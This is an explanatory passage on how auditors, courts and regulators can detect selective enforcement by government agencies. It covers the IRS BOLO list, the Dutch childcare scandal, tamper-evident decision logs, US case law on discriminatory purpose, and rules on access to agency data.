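An official can punish a handful of critics while barely changing any group's selection rate. Suppose a tax office audits 2 percent of 50,000 organisations, 200 of which have criticised the government. A fair system would audit about four critics on average. If officials add four more, the total is eight, but a fair system would reach eight or more about one time in 20. This evidence is too weak to support an accusation, especially if the auditor has also tested other groups.

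The auditor cannot validly compare only the four added organisations with everyone else, because the auditor chose that group after seeing who was audited, and any four audited organisations have something in common. All four were audited, against 2 percent of the rest, which would put the odds of this happening by chance at less than one in six million, but that figure would be valid only if the auditor had chosen the group beforehand.

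Political Wire's *IRS Opens Criminal Probes Into Left-Wing Groups* (2026) reports that the New York Times obtained a memo showing the IRS had opened four or more criminal cases in the Trump administration's campaign against left-wing groups. The pages the newspaper saw don't identify the targets, and the status of the investigations is unknown. Without knowing the targets, nobody can say how many other organisations gave the same grounds for investigation. A hit rate would also reveal little with so few cases. Even if four investigations all found nothing, the true rate for such cases could be as high as 53 percent.

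The reports connect AI only loosely with the events, and neither links it to the choice of which groups to investigate. *The IRS Has Launched at Least 4 Criminal Probes Into Left-Wing Groups* (Walker, 2026) describes how the IRS worked with the FBI to investigate demonstrations outside an immigration jail in Newark, New Jersey. IRS officials reviewed protesters' finances, including their Venmo payments, and looked into organisations that the administration believed were funding the protests. According to the memo, facial recognition and databases for analysing tattoos helped to identify some of the demonstrators. The government was already investigating the protest when it used these tools.

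Rates can't settle such cases, so an auditor has to find out who asked for each one and why. US law bars White House officials from requesting that the IRS start or stop an audit, according to Brookings' *Nonpartisanship*, so the name of the person behind a referral can be evidence of an offence. Brookings also reports that in an autumn 2025 survey, fewer than 20 percent of Treasury employees were confident they could report a suspected violation without retaliation. An auditor who relies on staff to report violations may therefore hear nothing.

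A complete log lets an auditor list the exceptions. Suppose Marta's department investigated 1,000 claims, of which 988 scored above the cut-off and went through the normal review, but the other 12 had no flag. An auditor can read all 12 files in a day. If seven of them belong to members of a tenants' association that had criticised the department, a manager will have to explain who referred them. There may be a good explanation, such as a tip about one landlord.

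### Political search terms at the IRS

This check fails if the rules themselves single out the targets, because then every selected case appears to have followed normal procedure. So the auditor also has to read the rules, including versions no longer in use.

In 2010, IRS staff who handled applications for tax-exempt status began circulating a spreadsheet of things to watch for, known as the BOLO ("be on the lookout") list. Its political search terms came to light after conservative groups complained about long delays and intrusive questions, members of Congress took up their complaints, and the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) began an audit.

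TIGTA's May 2013 report found that staff picked out applications for extra review if the group's name included "Tea Party", "Patriots" or "9/12". Other criteria included concern about government debt and criticism of how the country was run. Staff used inappropriate criteria for more than 18 months. By the end of May 2012, they had sent 298 applications to a team of specialists, 96 of them from groups with one of the three terms in their names. In December 2012, 160 applications were still open after 206 to 1,138 days.

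Those numbers alone would not have proved much. The other 202 applications came from groups with none of the three terms in their names, and comparing rates would have required knowing how many similar groups on the left had applied and avoided extra review. But the spreadsheet listed the criteria in plain words.

TIGTA also used successive versions to trace how the criteria changed. In July 2011, a senior manager had the names replaced with neutral wording about political activity and lobbying. In January 2012, staff changed the list again to cover groups that wanted to limit or expand government or to educate people about the Constitution. Managers restored neutral wording in May 2012, so an auditor who saw only that version would have found nothing objectionable.

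The 2013 report focused on conservative groups, and many readers concluded that the IRS had singled out only the right. TIGTA's second report, in September 2017, examined 17 other criteria that the IRS had used at various times between 2004 and 2013. They included "Progressive", "Occupy", "Green Energy" and successors to ACORN, a community organising network that had closed. A genuine extract from an agency's instructions can therefore mislead, so the agency should keep the whole history of those instructions, including entries nobody has complained about.

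### Nationality in the Dutch childcare system

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and demanded large sums back, a scandal that led the government to resign in January 2021. Parents, their lawyers and journalists at Trouw and RTL Nieuws had gathered evidence that the authority treated people with foreign backgrounds more harshly. The Dutch Data Protection Authority then investigated how the tax authority used nationality.

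The regulator reported in July 2020 that the software that scored applications for risk used whether an applicant had Dutch nationality as an indicator. It found this use unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its handling of nationality data. Because nationality was among the model's inputs, the regulator could make this finding without estimating anyone's risk or comparing hit rates.

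To measure how much an indicator raised anyone's score, an auditor needs the archived model, not just a list of its inputs, because the model can score the same applications again with the nationality field changed. An input list also wouldn't have revealed the problem in Marta's department, where the software overstates the risk of group B even though it receives no information about groups.

### Keeping a language model's instructions

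The instructions given to a language model serve the same purpose as the BOLO list, but they are easier to change without anyone noticing. Suppose that on 3 March a manager in Marta's department adds the sentence "Treat membership of a tenants' association as a possible sign of subletting", and removes it a week later. If the department archives its instructions only at the end of each month, the archive will not include that sentence.

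The department should therefore keep a record of the exact instructions used in every case. To save space, it can store each version once, with its author, date and reason for the change, and put a reference to the version used in each case's record. If 900 records from early March refer to a version that isn't in the archive, the auditor knows that the version is missing and which claimants it affected.

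The log should include everything the model received, which may be more than the manager's text. A supplier may have added hidden instructions, and the software may have retrieved policy documents or notes from earlier cases. At the National Endowment for the Humanities, the question put to ChatGPT became public because grant recipients sued.

An instruction history will not show a preference that a developer trained into a model with selected examples, because no written instruction expresses it. An auditor would have to look for such a preference with paired tests, and should also ask the agency to archive its training data.

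### Making alterations visible

Records can also disappear. In June 2014, the IRS told Congress that it had lost many of Lois Lerner's emails when her hard drive failed in 2011. Lerner had run the agency's division for tax-exempt organisations. TIGTA later found that in March 2014, after Congress had asked for the emails, IRS employees had erased 422 backup tapes that probably held as many as 24,000 of them. It found no evidence that the employees meant to hide anything, but without the lost records nobody could fully check the agency's account of what had happened.

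The first protection is append-only storage, which lets staff and software add entries but not change or delete them. If an investigator in Marta's department corrects the entry that wrongly lists a violation, the correction becomes a new entry and the original stays. However, whoever administers the storage may be able to replace all of it.

Hashes make such a replacement detectable. A hash function turns a record of any length into a short string of characters, and changing even one digit of the record produces a completely different string. The department can link its entries by calculating

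hᵢ = H( hᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(rᵢ) )

where rᵢ is entry number i, H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two strings together. Each hash therefore depends on every earlier entry. If somebody changes Marta's score from 0.33 to 0.41 after she complains, the hash of her entry changes, and so does every hash after it.

An administrator could alter an entry and then recalculate the whole chain. To make this detectable, the department sends the latest hash each evening to a body it doesn't control, such as a court or the national audit office. The outside body receives one line of text a day and learns nothing about any claimant. Years later, an auditor can recompute the chain from the department's log and compare it with the hashes the outside body holds. If they match, nobody has altered the entries since the hashes covering them were sent.

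A variant called a hash tree combines the entries in pairs, then combines the pairs, and so on until a single hash covers the whole batch. With 40,000 entries, Marta would need only 16 other hashes to check that her record is in the lodged batch, without seeing anyone else's data. Each record should include a long random number, or an outsider could guess its contents and test the guesses against the hash.

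None of this proves that an entry was true when someone made it, or reveals cases that staff never entered. The department can reduce the risk of missing cases by numbering claims as they arrive and checking the total against an independent count, such as the number of renewal forms the post room received. It can also set up the system so that no flag reaches a caseworker until the log contains its entry.

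The same technique can show that the department really chose claimants for random checks at random. The department first lodges a hash of the numbered pool of claimants. It then selects whom to check by applying a fixed formula to a number that nobody could have known in advance, such as the result of the next national lottery draw. An official who singled out a particular claimant could no longer claim that the choice was random.

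### How long to keep the log

An agency needs to keep its records for as long as the tests require. Marta's department would need nearly four years of data to detect a difference between hit rates of 40 and 35 percent. Six months of records would give the auditor 200 cases from B, and even with 200 from each group, the auditor could reliably detect only gaps of about 13 percentage points or more.

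Misconduct also takes time to discover. TIGTA published its findings on the BOLO list almost three years after IRS staff first circulated the list. If the IRS had deleted old versions after six months, the most revealing ones would have been gone before the audit began.

Keeping personal data for years is also risky. The Dutch tax authority should have deleted its data on people's second nationalities in January 2014, but in May 2018 its systems still listed about 1.4 million people as dual nationals. An agency can limit the risk by setting different retention periods for different parts of the log. Instructions, model versions and cut-offs contain little or no personal data, so it can keep them permanently. It can delete individual case records after perhaps five or ten years, depending on how long appeals and audits take. Because each link in the log's hash chain uses only the hash of a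 record, the agency can delete the record, keep its hash, and still verify the rest.

### Legal duties in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act has the most explicit logging rules, but they don't apply yet. Article 12 requires suppliers to build high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their working lives. Article 19 requires suppliers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and Article 26 applies the same duty to agencies and companies that use the systems. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the digital omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the kinds of system that public agencies typically use. For systems that public authorities start using before that date, the deadline is 2 August 2030.

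The high-risk category covers AI that helps authorities grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits, as well as several uses in policing and immigration. Software that only does preparatory work is exempt, unless it profiles people. The act's preamble says that systems meant for tax offices' administrative proceedings should not count as high-risk law-enforcement systems, so the act may not require logging for a model that selects returns for ordinary audits.

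Article 12 also leaves the contents of the log fairly open. It requires the log to cover events that help people identify risks and monitor how the system works, but it lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified it. A benefits department could arguably comply without storing a snapshot of its pool or the outcomes of its checks, and most of the statistical tests would be impossible without those records.

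In the United States, the main rules are in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), which the director of the White House budget office issued on 3 April 2025. Agencies must update an inventory of their AI uses every year and keep a central record of those they class as high-impact. An independent reviewer must examine each high-impact use before the agency accepts its risks. The memo doesn't cover AI in national security systems (AGORA, *Memo 25-21*, 2025), and it only encourages agencies to record where the training data of purchased systems came from.

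For high-impact uses, agencies must test a system before deploying it, assess its likely impact and monitor it afterwards. *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI* explains that they had 365 days to document that they were doing so. They must also publish any waiver. These duties apply to whole systems, and the memo doesn't require a log of individual decisions, so an agency could comply fully and still be unable to show why it chose a particular taxpayer. Karanicolas similarly considers rules based on risk assessment less effective against harm to individuals than against structural harm.

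The Department of Agriculture missed the April 2026 deadline for putting the minimum practices in place for its critical AI systems because it had given priority to introducing AI, MeriTalk reports. *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (USDA OIG, 2026) recommends that the department set up a process for continually reviewing its AI inventory.

The IRS had 126 active AI uses in its inventory in June 2025, according to GAO, but 65 of them were too sensitive for public reporting or were exempt as research. IRS policy requires the agency's chief data and analytics officer to keep that inventory, arrange independent reviews of high-impact uses, and make sure staff catalogue the agency's custom-built AI code and the data used to develop and test it. Such a catalogue would be a good start on the model-version field of a decision log.

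In September 2026, TIGTA reported that only one of the five IRS AI uses it examined had documents describing how staff had tested the data, according to *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026). Managers told TIGTA that they had checked the data in every case but had not made it a priority to write down or standardise their procedures. They may well have done the checks, but without records an outsider can't verify that, or find out whether anyone compared the quality of the data for different groups of taxpayers.

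TIGTA warned that the lack of written procedures could lead to inaccurate, biased or unreliable results. The IRS agreed with its recommendations and said it had already adopted standard procedures for assessing data. It also promised to complete impact assessments for the high-impact systems in use as of November 2026.

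## Who can get the data, and by what route

An agency can keep a complete decision log without showing it to anyone. The tests an outsider can run depend on their level of access, which can range from published totals to the system itself.

| Access | What the auditor gets | Tests it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Published group rates | Selection and hit rates for each group | Robust outcome test, and the threshold test if the rates are broken down by office |
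| Case-level data in a secure room | One row for each case in the pool, with inputs, score, decision, outcome and group | Adjusted benchmark tests, risk-adjusted regression, calibration within groups, hit rates near the cut-off, comparisons of caseworkers |
| Ability to query the model | A score or recommendation for any file the auditor submits | Paired tests |
| Full access | The archived model, every version of its instructions, and the complete logs | Reruns of live decisions, searches for wording that singles out a group, lists of cases that bypassed the software |

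In a secure room, researchers analyse records on computers that the data holder controls, and take away only totals that its staff have checked.

In Marta's department, published rates alone would indicate a double standard against group B. Case-level data would show that it came from the group's inflated scores, but paired tests on the model would not detect it. Full access might show the cause, such as training data that counts unanswered letters as violations.

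An agency can also grant access but limit the number of queries. The earlier paired test needed about 690 pairs, or 1,380 queries, so an auditor limited to 500 would probably miss the same bias.

### Proving intent in US courts

In the United States, people who think an agency singled them out usually rely on the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The classic successful case is *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886). San Francisco required a permit to run a laundry in a wooden building. Officials refused about 200 Chinese applicants but let 80 other people operate under similar conditions. The ordinance didn't mention race, and the city gave no reason for the difference. The Supreme Court held that applying a law that appears fair "with an evil eye and an unequal hand" denies equal protection.

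In the U.S. Supreme Court case *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a Black man sentenced to death in Georgia for killing a white police officer relied on a study of more than 2,000 murder cases. After the study adjusted for 39 non-racial factors, the odds of a death sentence were 4.3 times as high if the victim was white. The effect was most striking in cases of middling severity, where prosecutors and juries had the most discretion. Among those cases, 34 percent of those with white victims ended in a death sentence, compared with 14 percent of those with Black victims. The Court assumed that the study was statistically valid but ruled against McCleskey by five votes to four, holding that he had to prove that the people who decided his own case had acted with a discriminatory purpose.

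The U.S. Supreme Court had already defined purpose in *Wayte v. United States* (1985). About 674,000 young men had failed to register for possible military service, and the government pursued only those who reported themselves or were reported by others. The first 13 it charged had all declared their refusal, some only in a letter to the government. David Wayte, one of the 13, argued that the government was punishing protest. Officials had known that their policy would fall mainly on outspoken objectors, but the Court held that Wayte also had to show they chose it at least partly "because of" its effect on that group, and not merely "in spite of" it.

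It also mattered which men the Court compared. Among all 674,000 men, the government had picked only objectors who made themselves known. The Court instead compared only the men the government knew about, and found that the government had treated them alike. An agency that works from public tips could likewise argue that it treats everyone it knows about alike.

Proof of a double standard therefore establishes a discriminatory effect but not a purpose. It may be stronger evidence of purpose when software makes the selection. In *McCleskey*, the Court said that it is hard to infer a policy from the verdicts of hundreds of different juries, each weighing countless factors, whereas an employer's decisions over time can fairly be attributed to the employer. It also said that an employer can explain a disparity, while jurors can't be called to testify about their reasons. An agency that runs one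 model with a fixed set of inputs looks more like the employer. Even if a court accepted this comparison, it would need grounds for thinking that somebody wanted the result. If officials in Marta's department learned that the model overstated group B's risk and left it running, that alone would show only awareness.

According to *Wayte*, a claimant doesn't have to prove intent when a rule openly classifies people by group. A single written instruction to a language model to treat a nationality as suspicious could therefore help a claimant more in court than years of hit rates.

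Under Britain's Equality Act, a practice that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful, even if it has no discriminatory purpose, unless the agency can show that it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

### The evidence Armstrong demands before disclosure

Most claimants can't prove intent without the agency's own documents. In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), Black defendants facing federal crack cocaine charges in California requested such documents after finding that the defendant was Black in all 24 crack cases the local federal defenders' office closed in 1991. The trial judge ordered the government to list three years of similar cases with the defendants' races and to explain how it chose whom to prosecute. The government refused, and the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in its favor.

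The Court held that before defendants can see such documents, they must offer credible evidence that the government could have prosecuted similarly situated people of another race but did not. It reasoned that disclosure takes up prosecutors' time and may reveal their strategy. The list of 24 cases did not meet this standard because it contained only people the government had prosecuted.

But a person alleging selective enforcement is usually asking for evidence about the people the agency passed over. The Court suggested that the defendants could have looked for people of other races whom California had prosecuted and whom federal officers had known about but left alone. State court files are public, but no public file lists the benefit claimants whom nobody checked. If the *Armstrong* rule applied to Marta, she could see the agency's log only after showing that claimants in group A with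 her level of risk had gone unchecked, which is what the log records.

The Court also rejected the lower court's presumption that people of all races commit all types of crime. It cited figures showing that more than 90 percent of people sentenced for crack trafficking in 1994 were Black. Those figures have the selective labels problem, because they count only people whom police and prosecutors had already pursued.

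The U.S. Supreme Court applied the rule again in *United States v. Bass* (2002), reversing a disclosure order in a death penalty case.

### Exceptions and recent cases

Three federal appeals courts have since relaxed the rule for claims against police and investigators, rather than prosecutors, partly because nobody keeps records of the people whom officers ignored. Justia's *United States v. Washington* (2017) summarises one of these rulings, from a case in which agents invented a drug stash house for suspects to rob. Under that ruling, a judge may order limited disclosure, or examine the government's data privately first, even if the defendant hasn't met the full *Armstrong* standard. The legal scholar Guy Rubinstein finds that a growing number of state and federal courts have made selective enforcement easier to prove.

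Defendants can still lose under the looser standard. The Third Circuit (2025), the appeals court that decided *Washington*, upheld a decision to deny disclosure to Foster, a prisoner charged over contraband. His sample was small, and the government had produced a policy indicating that investigators had no discretion. An agency could also argue that software with a fixed cut-off leaves no discretion, although someone chose the cut-off and the data used to produce the score.

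Evidence about how a case began can work better than statistics for obtaining disclosure. In *United States of America v. Kseniia Petrova* (2026), a magistrate judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts ordered disclosure to a Russian researcher at Harvard charged with smuggling frog embryos. Petrova claimed both selective prosecution and vindictive prosecution, meaning prosecution for exercising a legal right. The judge pointed out that the investigation had come from Homeland Security Investigations' national headquarters, not its local office. It began only after another court had scheduled a hearing on Petrova's challenge to her detention, and prosecutors filed the charge two days before that hearing. When the government objected to the order, Fick & Marx LLP's *Defendant Kseniia Petrova’s Response to Government’s Objections* cited a Tennessee judge's decision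 in May 2026 to dismiss charges against Kilmar Abrego Garcia as vindictive.

In Chicago, four people charged over a protest at an immigration facility sought records of any pressure from Washington. Bloomberg Law's *Selective Prosecution Claim in Chicago ICE Protest Case Set Back* (2026) reports that the judge curtailed their request and cited prosecutors' assertion that no relevant communications with the White House existed. If a log showed who referred each case, a court could check such an assertion against it.

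Civil lawsuits generally allow broader disclosure, which is how the National Endowment for the Humanities' grant recipients obtained emails and spreadsheets. But obtaining a model is still difficult. Chien, Zink and Chen (2025), in *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination*, examined 15 US legal actions over algorithms and identified barriers to information as one of five problems that need more research. In one action, which closely resembles selective enforcement, homeowners accuse the insurer State Farm of using software that predicts more fraud from Black policyholders and so subjects their claims to greater scrutiny.

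In US employment cases about unequal effects, the claimant may also have to prove that a less discriminatory model would have worked as well. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do this without seeing the disputed model. The claimant needs test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the model's size and how much data it was trained on. They then train as few as seven small models and extrapolate from them the best trade-off between accuracy and equal selection rates that a model as large as the disputed one could achieve. So far, Cen and colleagues have tested the method only on artificial data. The method could show that a disparity was avoidable, but not that thresholds differed.

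### Information requests and the fraudster argument

A request under freedom of information law costs little and requires no evidence of wrongdoing, but the agency can often withhold what an auditor most needs. In the transparency record for its advances model, DWP marks 17 fields as withheld under section 31 of the Freedom of Information Act. That section lets agencies withhold information whose release would be likely to hinder law enforcement, unless the public interest in releasing it is at least as strong as the public interest in withholding it. The withheld fields include the model's name and version, how often DWP uses it, and how complete and representative its training data is.

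The argument for secrecy is that fraudsters would adapt. If they learned that a new bank account raises the risk score, they would use an old one, and the model would then flag mostly honest people with new accounts. Even referral rates by group can help them. DWP's published ratios show that the model refers applicants aged 35 to 44 least often, so a fraudster making up a date of birth could choose one in that range.

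This is a good reason to keep the inputs and the cut-off from the public, but not from an auditor bound to secrecy. It is a weak reason to withhold a version number or an account of gaps in the training data, which wouldn't help anyone get a false claim through. An agency can also publish details of a model after retiring it, if its successor works differently. Random checks still catch some fraudsters who have learned to keep their scores low.

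Legal pressure can obtain more information, but it is slow. In 2021 the campaign group Foxglove and the Greater Manchester Coalition of Disabled People began trying to find out how another DWP fraud algorithm worked. After three years they had learned that it gave each claimant a risk score, and that caseworkers didn't see the score and received a random mix of high-risk and low-risk cases. Foxglove's *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* concludes that, as far as Foxglove knew, the algorithm wasn't causing unfair investigations of disabled people. The disclosures it reports don't include selection rates by group, so they can't rule out a disparity in whose cases reached caseworkers.

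Parliament got further with DWP than the Public Law Project, which described the department's answers to its requests as "systematically opaque". The Project gave evidence to the Public Accounts Committee, and after the committee criticised the lack of transparency, DWP promised to publish its fairness analyses. But DWP still told the committee that it didn't want to give more detail on how it would prevent unfair effects.

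### Inspectors, audit offices and regulators

Official watchdogs can demand records without first showing that anything is wrong. US inspectors general have a legal right to their agency's records and can subpoena documents from outside the government. The Treasury's inspector general for tax used that right to obtain successive versions of the IRS's list of political search terms. But inspectors general work inside the departments they examine, and the president can dismiss them. President Trump removed about 17 in January 2025. A federal judge later ruled that the dismissals were illegal but didn't reinstate those who sued.

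National audit offices are more independent of the government of the day. The head of GAO serves a 15-year term and reports to Congress, while the head of Britain's National Audit Office is an officer of the House of Commons with a single ten-year term. Both offices have statutory rights to see departments' documents. They could report that a model's thresholds differ, but neither can order an agency to change the model. The British office is also barred from questioning the merits of a policy.

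Some regulators can impose penalties, as the Dutch data protection authority did over the use of nationality in childcare benefits. The EU's AI Act also provides for bodies that protect fundamental rights to obtain the documentation of high-risk systems and request a technical test if the documents aren't enough. A regulator's findings are harder to trust when the evidence stays secret. For example, outsiders can't check the classified material that reassured the Independent Monitoring Authority about DWP's model.

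### How Stanford researchers reached the tax data

Academic partners can supply skills that an agency lacks. On his first day in office, President Biden ordered federal agencies to assess how their programmes affected racial equity. To do this for tax audits, Treasury economists worked with a team at Stanford and gave it anonymised tax returns to analyse. According to Stanford HAI's *IRS Disproportionately Audits Black Taxpayers* (2023), the IRS had neither the impetus nor the ability to do such an analysis before the order.

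The researchers had case-level data but not the IRS's secret selection algorithm, so they had to infer how it worked from simulations that depended on the agency's random audits. With access to the algorithm, they could have tested it directly.

The partnership also had to comply with tax secrecy. Section 6103 of the US tax code makes returns confidential, with exceptions for some people, including Treasury staff who need them for tax administration. Unauthorised disclosure can be a crime. Under the same section, no law requires the IRS to reveal how it selects returns if the Treasury decides that disclosure would seriously impair enforcement. A taxpayer who suspects selective enforcement generally can't see other people's returns, which makes it very hard to show that similar taxpayers weren't audited.

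### What bank examiners do

US lenders have tested their models for discrimination for decades, under laws from 1968 and 1974. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists about how the testing works. Everyone they interviewed at a regulated lender described a dedicated fair-lending team.

These teams typically rate each model by how directly it affects customers, then review its inputs. Some keep green, yellow and red lists of variables, with red ones banned. Teams also test whether the riskiest models' outcomes differ by group. If the outcomes differ, many teams look for a less discriminatory algorithm, meaning one that performs about as well with a smaller disparity. Most remove one input at a time and retrain. A few build thousands of candidate models and choose the fairest among those within 1 or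 2 percent of the best performance.

Interviewees said the main motive was supervision, more than lawsuits. Regulators routinely send examiners into banks, whether or not they suspect discrimination, and can demand changes before turning to formal enforcement. US employment law, by contrast, relies almost entirely on complaints from people who think they have suffered discrimination. A lawyer at one lender said without the legal risk, "we wouldn't even do this review."

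Supervision hasn't made lenders' fairness tests good. Regulators never specified a method or an acceptable disparity, so practice varies widely. Some teams mainly produce documents that justify a disparity to an examiner. Business managers can reject a fairer model, and some lenders accept no loss of performance. Testing often covers only race and sex, although the law protects other groups. One lender considered a model low-risk if its predictions were no more unequal than past default rates. A model that reproduced an old double standard would also pass that test.

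Keeping group data away from the people who build models also has a drawback. In the interviews, several lenders let only a separate team see race data or test results, and one engineer said developers would be told to change a model without learning what was wrong with it. Another lender lets developers run an automatic bias check but limits how many times they can run it, so they can't work out customers' race from the results. A benefits department could limit checks in the same way.

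Black and colleagues didn't interview anyone from smaller lenders or state regulators, and the people they did interview may have described their own compliance work too favorably. Even so, an agency that audits itself compares poorly. DWP chose its own test, decided which results counted as "good", and published them when it was ready. It has no regular examiner who can reject the method or require a better model.

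### The 2025 orders on equity and disparate impact

Supervision depends on what the current government wants examiners to look for. On his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked the equity order behind the tax study. That ended the general instruction to run such reviews but didn't forbid agencies from running them. In April 2025 he ordered agencies to limit the use of disparate-impact liability, under which a practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effects even if nobody intended them.

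According to Black and colleagues, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated in a memo that it would not pursue lending bias cases "based solely on statistical evidence", which essentially ended its disparate-impact reviews. It later removed disparate-impact liability from its main fair-lending regulation. Courts have consistently read the underlying statute as prohibiting disparate impact, so the change doesn't settle what the law requires. In December 2025, the Justice Department also dropped disparate-impact rules that had covered state and local bodies receiving its funds, including many police forces.

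These changes matter for selective enforcement because US law will usually treat an unintentional double standard as a disparate impact. The constitutional claim is still available, but it requires proof of discriminatory purpose.

### Laws on sensitive data

An auditor with full access to a model may still have no legal right to know which group each person belongs to. European data protection law restricts the use of data on race, religion, political opinions and health, among other things. Article 10(5) of the AI Act makes an exception for providers of high-risk systems, who may use such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must keep the sensitive data secure and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

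As originally enacted, the exception doesn't cover agencies that merely use a system, and it bars the supplier from passing the data to anyone else. An outside auditor therefore needs another legal basis. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the exception to users.

A provision of British law lets organisations process data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation to monitor equal treatment, but it doesn't cover political opinions. The US Privacy Act generally bars federal agencies from keeping records of how people exercise their rights to free speech and religion, unless a statute or the person concerned permits it, or the records fall within an authorised law enforcement activity. This protects critics from being put on official lists, but it also makes it harder for an agency to find out whether it targets them.

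### Cryptographic proofs

An agency can use cryptography to prove some facts about a model without revealing it. The agency first publishes a commitment, a short code that ties the agency to one exact model without revealing the model's contents. For each decision, it can then produce a zero-knowledge proof, which lets anyone verify that a statement is true without learning anything else. Marta could verify that the committed model, given her recorded details, produced a score of 0.33. An auditor could verify that the department used the same model and cut-off for every claim, or that the model's selection rates on a committed set of cases differ by less than a stated amount.

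Such proofs would prevent the agency from showing auditors one model and using another on live cases. They could also reduce the conflict between secrecy and scrutiny, because the inputs and weights stay hidden. But generating the proofs takes far more computing than running the model, which makes them expensive for large language models.

A proof also covers only the statement somebody chose to prove. It can't show that Marta's recorded details are correct, that the committed cases include everyone in the pool, or that caseworkers treated the flags evenly. Even if Marta's department proved that it applied a cut-off of 0.30 to every claimant, group B would still face the lower threshold. To prove that the thresholds are equal, the department would need reliable outcomes for both groups near the cut-off, which cryptography can't supply.
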